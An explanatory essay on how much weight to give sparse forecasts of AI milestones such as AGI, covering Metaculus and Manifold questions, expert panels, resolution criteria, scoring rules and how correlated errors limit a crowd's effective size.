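# How much weight to give sparse forecasts on rare AI milestones

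## What sparse forecasts on AI milestones look like

A forecast of an AI milestone is a numerical estimate of whether or when AI will do something for the first time, such as prove a famous conjecture or match human professionals across most office work (roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Journalists cite these forecasts, and policymakers and grant-makers consult them, because there are no earlier occurrences to extrapolate from. Some milestone questions attract well over a thousand forecasters, but many attract only a dozen or two. A forecast is sparse when few people have contributed to it (roughly under 30) or few of them have updated their numbers lately. Anyone using a sparse forecast has to decide how much it should change their own view.

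### Yes/no questions and "when" questions

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0% and 100%. Someone who forecasts 70% expects the event but allows a 30% chance that it won't happen, so we need the outcomes of many forecasts, not just one, to judge whether 70% was a good number.

A forecast on a yes/no question is a single probability. On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, 129 people had answered by July 2026 whether the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and their combined answer was 87%. On a "when" question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, and the site summarizes the result as a median and two quartiles. For the first "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than full AGI, the lower quartile in July was 23 September 2026, the median was 3 September 2027 and the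 upper quartile was 1 November 2029. The crowd therefore put a quarter of its probability before the first date, half between the first and the last, and a quarter after the last. Readers can also get a yes/no forecast for any date from the full distribution. For example, the crowd gave a 50% chance of a weakly general system by 3 September 2027.

Some milestones may never happen, and "when" forecasts handle this differently. Metaculus can leave the end of the date scale open, so forecasters can put some probability beyond the last date shown. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of specialists, split its AGI question into whether and when. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this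 happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The second part gives 2050 as the median date if AGI happens at all, which is not the same as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two parts gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median of one answer times the median of another need not equal the median of the products. Still, the gap is large enough that a reader should check whether a median date assumes the milestone will happen before using it.

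### Where the forecasts come from

Metaculus is the best-known platform that averages opinions. Anyone can sign up, and forecasters stake no money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes. Its public aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. A median resists outliers, but in a small group it can jump when one person leaves. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, though the other two haven't changed their forecasts.

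In prediction markets, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. The two biggest, Kalshi and Polymarket, use real money, while Manifold uses play money. When The Information looked at AI bets, Kalshi and Polymarket traders put 11% to 15% on OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year, which is much easier to check than whether AGI has been achieved. Markets can be just as thin as forecasting platforms. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a Metaculus question and its resolution rules, had 23 traders, against about 1,900 forecasters on the original. Its expected date was in 2036. That is an average, which a long tail of late dates pulls upward, so it isn't directly comparable with a Metaculus median. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* had ten traders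 and a price of exactly 50%. With so few trades, a price like that may carry hardly any information.

The third source is recruited panels, whose organisers choose the participants and ask them all the same questions in the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the two panels that matter most for AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest on threats to humanity's survival, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP, which began in 2025, is larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, though not all of them answer every time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

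LEAP has enough forecasters that its panel is not sparse by headcount, but its forecasts go out of date. It surveys its members roughly monthly on changing topics, and it first repeated a question after about nine months. That question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Over that time, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, and the experts' rose by 0.20. Someone relying on the first survey in the eighth month would not have known that its numbers were out of date.

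AI systems are now a fourth source. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional tournament questions. Readers can also ask them questions that no platform hosts, which removes some of the scarcity. According to Alexander, researchers do not yet know how far this success carries over to less traditional questions, such as forecasts that depend on some other event happening first. Many AI milestone questions have that form.

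### How small the crowds are

The AGI questions that Metaculus listed in July 2026 show the sparseness most clearly. The table shows a selection, with the middle half of the crowd's distribution in brackets where available.

| Question | Forecasters | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first weakly general AI system | about 1,800 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Date of the first general AI system | about 1,900 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
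| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 357 | 28 (8 to 117) |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 168 | 1% |
| Human mind uploading within five years after AGI | 85 | 4.5% |
| World economic growth five years after AGI | 35 | 7.4% a year (3.4% to 11.6%) |
| US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI | 28 | 39.7% (17.7% to 55.6%) |
| World GDP per person (biological humans) five years after AGI | 18 | $25,700 ($19,000 to $36,200) |
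| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people five years after AGI | 14 | 71 (41 to 103) |

The listing had eleven questions about the world five years after AGI. Nine had between 14 and 41 forecasters, and five had fewer than 30. These sparse forecasts appear in the same layout and with the same number of decimal places as those with many forecasters. Other AI questions on the site had even fewer forecasters. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 70% chance, based on nine forecasters, that the top two AI labs' combined revenue will pass $1 trillion a year in 2030. Three people had forecast whether governments will nationalise certain AI companies before 2030.

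Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions from a themed week, opened on 22 July 2024 and stays open until January 2036. Interest faded quickly on at least some of the questions. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the global annual death rate* (2024), the infectious-disease question in the last row of the table, had 15 forecasters in August 2025 and 14 the following July, and the estimate moved only from 69 to 71. Forecasts on the site stand until their owners change or withdraw them, so some of those 14 people may not have thought about the question this year. The employee who announced the series seems to have anticipated this problem. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* advises readers to defer to the Community Prediction on short-term geopolitics, but on certain long-term questions to look into the forecasters' reasoning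 before giving their numbers much weight.

### Few forecasters, a long horizon, unclear resolution

Sparse milestone forecasts tend to have three weaknesses at once, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one does not fix the others.

Having few forecasters means that one person's opinion, or one person's mistake, can move the result. More people would help with that.

A long horizon, meaning a long time between a forecast and the date when anyone can check it, is a separate problem, because over many years the world can change in ways that no crowd of any size foresees. The question on the first general AI system had about 1,900 forecasters in both June and July 2026, yet its median moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The wait to check a forecast can be long, as with the infectious-disease question. If the first general AI system arrived on the November 2030 median, the five-year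 mark would fall in November 2035, within two months of the question's scheduled end.

Unclear resolution concerns the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and warns that good questions are harder to write for events further in the future. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are uncertain, for example because news reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Neither kind of question is scored, so both are left out of the site's record of accuracy.

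Even clear criteria may cover a different event from the one a reader has in mind. LEAP asked a large panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert put the even-odds date at 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many people would call that a government restriction on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that it did not count, because the models were already out. The AGI questions have a bigger problem of the same sort, and the numbers in the table don't mean much until it is settled what those questions require.

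### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

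The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, their scores are nearly the same, at −0.01 and −0.001. If it doesn't, they are −4.6 and −6.9. The Brier score barely separates the two forecasts when the event doesn't happen (0.980 and 0.998). This matters for milestones because many forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and the choice of score determines how heavily an overconfident one is penalized.

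Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they really believe. Simply awarding people the probability they gave to the right answer would not be proper. In Metaculus's example of a die roll, someone who correctly thinks a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 under this simpler rule by saying so, and 0.80 by claiming the chance is 5%.

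The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to forecasts of dates and quantities. It treats every point on the scale as a yes/no question, such as "will it have happened by this date?", and adds up the Brier scores at all the points. As with the Brier score, lower is better. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on the start of 2028 and half on the start of 2032, and the event comes at the start of 2030. For each of the four years between 2028 and 2032, the gap between the forecast and the outcome is 0.5, whose square is 0.25, so the CRPS is 4 × 0.25 = 1 year. A forecaster who had put all the probability on the start of 2033 would score 3 years, which is the size of the error.

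Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70 of every 100 events they give a 70% chance occur. Metaculus reports roughly this match for its Community Prediction. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a similar general result across about a million resolved questions on four platforms, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration across a large collection of forecasts does not show that any one of them is reliable, especially an unusual one based on 14 forecasters.

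A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If 6 of the last 20 products of some type shipped late, the base rate for lateness is 30%. A first-of-its-kind event has no base rate of its own, so forecasters borrow one from a wider class, and their choice of class can affect the forecast more than anything else they do. For example, a class with 2 successes in 10 cases gives a base rate of 20%, while a broader class with 5 in 100 gives 5%.

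### What it means to give a forecast weight

A forecast is easier to combine with one's own estimate when both are on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% probability becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.39 and 20% becomes about −1.39. The scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04, while moving from 1% to 0.1% is a step of 2.3, which fits the intuition that one chance in a thousand is a very different claim from one in a hundred.

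The weight of a forecast, w, is the share between 0 and 1 that it gets in an average with one's own prior estimate:

new log-odds = (1 − w) × own log-odds + w × forecast log-odds

Suppose a reader thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of happening by some date and then finds a sparse forecast of 40%. The log-odds are −2.20 and −0.41. If the reader gives the forecast a weight of w = 0.3, the new log-odds are 0.7 × (−2.20) + 0.3 × (−0.41) = −1.66, or a probability of about 16%. With w = 0.5, the probability would be about 21%. The result ranges from 10% at w = 0 to 40% at w = 1. Choosing w requires judging how the question was worded, who answered it and how many years remain.

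## Check which event the question describes

A forecast refers to the event described in the question's resolution criteria, not its title. Readers who start with the criteria can check whether an AI system already meets each clause, who would confirm it, and whether the event they care about could happen without meeting the criteria. On Metaculus, the background text on a question's page helps forecasters but affects resolution only in rare or old cases where the criteria can't stand on their own.

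### What counts as "weakly general AI"

One system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them, it must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- answer at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas correctly
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
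- explore all 24 rooms in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need knowledge of the world to interpret, such as "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long."

The schemas and the exam no longer challenge leading models. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But the SAT clause also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. A model can therefore far exceed the required ability without anyone outside the company being able to confirm that it meets the clause.

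The Turing test clause is harder to assess. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Models now do well in short versions. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language and culture expected to be difficult for the model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

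The Loebner finals were much tougher than Jones and Bergen's test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes four judges, each questioning a bot and a human for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Jones and Bergen's rounds lasted five minutes, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts. Metaculus's administrators have said that they read the clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. It is unclear how much harder such judges make the test. Among Jones and Bergen's 284 participants, people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were not consistently better at spotting the machine. That doesn't rule out an advantage for people who have practised unmasking chatbots.

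A chatbot also does better on a Turing test if it hides some of its abilities. Steve Worswick, who built the bot that won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, has pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway isn't very humanlike. A judge can also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developers forbid, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and recognising the refusal. For a model to pass, someone would have to set it up specifically for the test.

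Finishing the first level doesn't satisfy the Atari clause, because a player can do that after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two programs designed for exploration. One reached the last room in 60% of runs and the other in 62%, and their median successful runs took 43 million and 42 million frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run took nearly twice the time allowed. These programs are also specialists, whereas the clause requires the same system to play the game, sit the exam and chat with the judges.

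According to Blockchain News (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that models had met every benchmark except the Atari game. This counts the Turing test as passed, which is reasonable if a short test is enough and wrong if the test has to resemble the Loebner finals, so two people could agree about what AI can do and still give different dates.

The resolution date also depends partly on whether anyone is interested enough in an old video game to train a system on it. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* argues that a developer could fine-tune a model like GPT-5 on the SAT, the schemas and the game, producing a single system that does all three without being general in any interesting sense. A company would gain little from doing this. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the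 Metaculus median was October 2025. One trader who bet no gave the Atari game and the single-system rule as reasons.

### What counts as "general AI"

Metaculus's harder question also has four clauses, which Manifold reproduces in full. A single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when connected to suitable robot hardware and given written instructions
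- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answers on the knowledge test or describe its progress on the model car.

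The last two clauses are probably within reach, though this is hard to confirm. Leading models have averaged about 90% on MMLU, but the 75% minimum applies to each subject, and developers usually publish only the average. APPS is no longer widely used, and the programming results that OpenAI highlights for GPT-6 Astra come from newer tests. The question remains open because of the first two clauses. Results from five-minute conversations are weak evidence of performance on a two-hour test with images and sound. The AGI Society lists evaluations of GPT-6 Astra in reasoning, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, but none in which it controls a robot.

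The question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest one counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria. The developers can make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. A general claim that AGI has arrived is not enough for the second route. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, so neither claimed that a system meets these particular criteria.

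### How much of the gap in dates comes from wording

LEAP, the standing expert panel, uses a third definition. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

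| Question | What is hardest to meet | Robot needed? | Cost limit? | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Long Turing test, Atari game | No | No | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Two-hour Turing test, model car | Yes | No | November 2030 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Beating top professionals across all office work | No | Yes | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus medians are from July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. They differ by just over three years, probably because the questions are worded differently. Both questions are on the same site and have crowds of nearly the same size, so those factors are unlikely to explain the gap.

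The 20-year gap between the second and third rows has several causes. Timing explains a little of it. The LEAP survey closed in May, and the Metaculus median was still February 2033 in June, so comparing forecasts from about the same time narrows the gap to 17 years. The choice of forecasters also matters. LEAP's superforecasters had a median of 2047 on the same AGI question, three years earlier than the experts. Groups can differ by more than that. When asked when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037.

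Changing the event while keeping the same people makes a bigger difference. The LEAP experts' median for the eight-hour tasks was 2030, 20 years before their median for AGI in the same survey. That difference is at least as large as the 17-year gap between LEAP and Metaculus. Wording therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, but the exact share is unknown because nobody has given both definitions to the same crowd.

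LEAP's definition is less strict in at least one respect. A system that did all office work better than top professionals but couldn't control a robot would meet LEAP's criteria and fail the Metaculus "general AI" criteria. For someone interested in office jobs, the Metaculus question could resolve too early, because a system could assemble a model car and pass some exams without being able to do an office job. It could also resolve too late, because office work doesn't require a robot.

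### Questions that end without an answer

Metaculus gives fairness as its main reason for resolving some questions as Ambiguous (the facts are unclear) or annulling them (the question doesn't fit the facts). If two readers reasonably understood a question differently, resolving it either way would give one of them a bad score through no fault of their own. Their combined forecast would also mix answers to two different questions.

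Annulment has three common causes. The question may not cover what happened. It may rest on an unstated assumption that fails, for example that an organisation will keep publishing its data. Or it may have no practical way to resolve No, which encourages forecasters to say Yes because the only other outcome is annulment. Metaculus also annuls a conditional question if its condition never comes true. It introduced annulment in April 2023, so an "Ambiguous" label on an older question may just mean that the question was badly written.

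A question can resolve as Ambiguous when its source disappears. The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, two years before Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The "weakly general AI" question refers to the same prize but has survived because its clause requires a test of that type, not an actual medal. Administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the question's text rules that out.

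Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open. They are most willing to do so early, or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning, because a late change in meaning would hurt forecasters who relied on the old wording.

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be in its top 1% by impact. A council is a person or group, named in the question's criteria, with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits them. This makes a question less likely to end unresolved, but forecasters then have to predict how particular people will interpret the criteria.

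### Questions that a person or panel decides

Some questions rely on judgement from the start, often because there is no agreed test. One question in the 2022 XPT tournament was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters estimated the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

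These numbers combine at least the chance that AGI exists by 2030 and the chance that Bostrom publicly agrees in time. An expert who gave AGI a 12% chance, and Bostrom a 75% chance of affirming it, would answer 9%. So would an expert who put those chances at 18% and 50%. A reader who sees only the forecast can't distinguish these two views. A false alarm is also possible, since Bostrom might affirm AGI when many others would not.

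LEAP's AGI question requires more than half of the panelists to agree that AGI exists. This protects against one person's eccentric view, but it still measures opinion, which can lag behind events or run ahead of them. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 used a vaguer and worse test, agreement among "industry experts", without saying who they were. One trader rejected those terms and called such experts biased.

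LEAP's first report originally presented a forecast of opinions as the probability of an event. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported their average answer, 23%, as the chance that the scenario would happen.

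The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the chance that the scenario will be the panel's most popular choice. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and another is only 51% sure of it. Both would answer 23%, and neither answer gives the chance that the scenario will be the most popular. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 23% of the vote may have almost no chance of winning the election.

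Readers spotted the problem in November 2025, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, published an explanation after discussing it with the institute. The institute corrected the report, which had presented a prediction about a vote as a probability. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The same correction applies to the 28% figure for the slow scenario.

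### Disputes over how to settle a market

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. In 2025 the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its sister markets deleted their account, which left traders to discuss what the question should mean. One proposal was to copy another market's rules, which depended on a high-quality adversarial Turing test.

The trader who proposed this test said openly that they were betting heavily on No, which a demanding test makes more likely. They argued that everyone agreed AGI would need to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, even if passing wasn't enough. Another trader on Manifold called the test useless because many humans would fail it if the examiners suspected they might be machines. Before this argument, traders were pricing an event they had not yet agreed how to define.

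Even a market tied to a public leaderboard can change meaning. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, with 26 traders, relies on official scores for a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The scoring rules became more generous after the market opened, and in April 2026 the market's creator chose to use the new rules because the data for the old ones wasn't public. Anyone who had bet on a late date under the old rules then had a bet on an easier target.

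A model can also have two valid scores on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that also keeps the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores are above this market's 50% threshold, so the choice of harness doesn't affect the answer, but it would if the threshold were 80%.

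### Translate the question into the event that matters

Suppose a question stands at 20%, and the reader cares about a related event. The reader needs two more estimates: the chance of the event if the question resolves Yes, and the chance if it resolves No. The translation is:

chance of event = P(Yes) × chance given Yes + P(No) × chance given No

If the event has a 70% chance given Yes and a 10% chance given No, its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, or 22%. This is close to the 20% chance of Yes, but the closeness is largely coincidental. More than a third of the 22% comes from cases in which the question resolves No and the event happens anyway.

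A question may also end with no answer. Because Metaculus doesn't score annulled or ambiguous questions, a forecaster who wants a good score should give the chance of Yes assuming that the question resolves properly. The reader therefore has to add the other case separately:

chance of event = (1 − chance of no answer) × previous result + chance of no answer × chance of event in that case

With a 15% chance of annulment, and a 50% chance of the event in that case, the overall probability of the event is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.187 + 0.075 = 0.262, or about 26%. The 50% is higher than the 10% for No because a question about AI is most likely to be annulled when AI develops in a way that its author didn't foresee, and in that case the event may well have happened.

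Most of the uncertainty usually lies in the reader's own two estimates. When a question's probability is low, the estimate for No matters more because No is more likely. Leaving annulment aside, raising the chance given No from 10% to 20% moves the result from 22% to 30%, while raising the chance given Yes from 70% to 80% moves it only to 24%.

The further apart the two estimates are, the more the forecast can matter. In the example they differ by 60 points, so a one-point change in the forecast changes the probability of the event by 0.6 points. On the "weakly general AI" question, the crowd gives even odds of a Yes by September 2027. Suppose the event is that AI can do most of an office worker's job by then. A reader might put this at 15% if the question has resolved Yes and 5% if it hasn't, which gives 10% overall. If the crowd became 90% confident, the reader's estimate would rise only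 to 14%.

Other people's opinions can sometimes help with these estimates. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% that the system that settles the "general AI" question won't seem like AGI to the market's creator. Taken literally, that means a 24% chance that the system will be AGI in the creator's sense if the question resolves Yes. But the market had seven traders and depends on one person's judgment, so the 24% is itself a sparse forecast.

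The translated figure is the one to combine with a prior estimate in log-odds, because using the original 20% would average opinions about two different events.

### Signs that a question deserves little weight

Some faults are in the question, so more forecasters or better ones wouldn't fix them:

- The event is about as likely given Yes as given No. If the two estimates are within about ten points of each other, even a perfect forecast of the question would barely change the reader's view.
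- Resolution depends on a test that nobody runs or plans to run, and the rules don't allow a substitute.
- One person decides without having committed to a definition, or the people choosing the definition have money or points riding on the answer.
- The threshold lies between two scores that a single system can get under different but defensible rules.
- Forecasters in the comments disagree about what would count, and no administrator has replied. Waiting is risky, because Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about wording that nobody raised while the question was open.
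- The number is a predicted share of a panel's votes, and the organiser hasn't published the chance of any outcome.
- The question could resolve Yes tomorrow but has no deadline or source that could ever make it resolve No.

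## Judge how much the number of forecasters matters

A forecast from 170 people usually deserves more trust than one from 17, but only a little more. Forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, so a crowd gets most of its accuracy from its first ten or so members.

### The error that averaging cannot remove

Suppose n people forecast the same quantity and we average their answers. Each person's error has variance σ², which is the average squared error if the errors are zero on average. Any two people's errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 means everyone makes the same error.

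The error of the mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n terms of σ², one per person, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one per ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the mean's error = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. If all the forecasters trust the same misleading benchmark, or none of them has heard about a secret project, they all miss in the same direction, and adding more people with the same information doesn't help.

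The effective number of forecasters is the number of fully independent people whose mean would be as accurate. Independent people have a variance of σ²/n, so setting the two variances equal gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 17 forecasters count as 17/5.8 = 2.9 independent ones, and 170 count as 170/51.7 = 3.3. Ten times as many people add less than half an independent forecaster. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many forecasters there are.

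| Forecasters | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The idea is decades old. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, discussed the same surprising result, that one more expert whose errors resemble the others' usually adds very little.

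Readers rarely know ρ, but they can still work out how much of the possible benefit a crowd provides. One forecaster's error variance is σ² and an infinite crowd's is ρσ², so averaging can remove at most (1−ρ)σ². A crowd of n removes a fraction 1 − 1/n of that, whatever ρ is. Three forecasters provide 67% of the possible benefit, ten provide 90%, 30 provide 97% and 300 provide 99.7%.

These figures describe a typical group of each size. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula holds for the average group drawn from any pool, even if some members are more accurate or more alike than others, as long as ρ is the pool's average. They also point out that the best and worst groups of a given size can perform very differently. A reader looking at five forecasters doesn't know whether they are one of the better or worse groups of five.

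### How alike forecasters' errors are

Diebold and colleagues estimated ρ from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists predict growth and inflation up to a year ahead. Using data from 1968 to 2023, they found correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for growth. For inflation, averaging five economists' forecasts cut the squared error by about 30% compared with one economist, and averaging 15 cut it by 33% to 39%. For growth, averaging five cut the error by only 13% to 16%. Adding more people beyond the first five to ten brought little further improvement.

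*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for ordinary human crowds. Part of the gap probably comes from what the economists were predicting. An unforeseen recession makes every growth forecast too high at once, which raises the correlation even if each economist did as well as anyone could have.

A measured correlation ρ mixes mistakes that better forecasters would have avoided with surprises that nobody could have foreseen. The reader would have missed the surprises too, so they are no reason to prefer one's own estimate to the crowd's. Only the avoidable shared mistakes make a crowd less useful than its size suggests. Too few AI milestones have resolved to measure these mistakes well, so 0.3 is a working assumption. It is at the top of Spiro's range because people who forecast AI milestones read many of the same company announcements and the same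 few models of AI timelines.

Chatbots could make forecasters' errors more correlated. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as 1.2 independent forecasters. If many people take their forecasts from such models, a crowd of 30 could count as little more than one independent forecaster. Spiro found no significant shift towards the models' answers in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The models are also old now, and people have had much more time to start relying on chatbots.

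Adding different kinds of forecasters helps more than adding similar ones. Ten forecasters with ρ = 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones, and ten more of the same kind raise that only to 3.0. If instead the ten newcomers come from another field, and their errors correlate at 0.3 with each other but only 0.1 with the first group's, the average correlation across all 20 falls to about 0.19 and the effective number rises to 4.3.

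Studies of AI forecasters give similar results. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of language models on 113 Metaculus questions, and the best ones joined accurate models that made different errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined weaker models in 16 comparison groups. With one method of combining, some pair matched or beat the benchmark in 11 groups, some trio in 12, and some set of four or five in 11.

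### What happened on Metaculus

The most direct evidence on small crowds comes from *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* by Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Dillon collected 626 resolved yes/no questions with horizons under a year and scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before late news could settle the answer.

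Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.026 to 0.002, so the data are compatible with no effect. If the estimate is right, going from 8 to 128 forecasters lowers the score by 0.048, which Dillon compares to replacing a perfectly calibrated 73% forecast with a perfectly calibrated 82% forecast. That is a useful improvement, but it takes 16 times as many people. Dillon also grouped the questions by crowd size, but the counts in that table add up to 825, not 626, so the regression is a safer guide.

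Questions with more forecasters may be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. This table covers 163 questions that had between 32 and 90 forecasters and weren't already close to 0% or 100%.

| Forecasters so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

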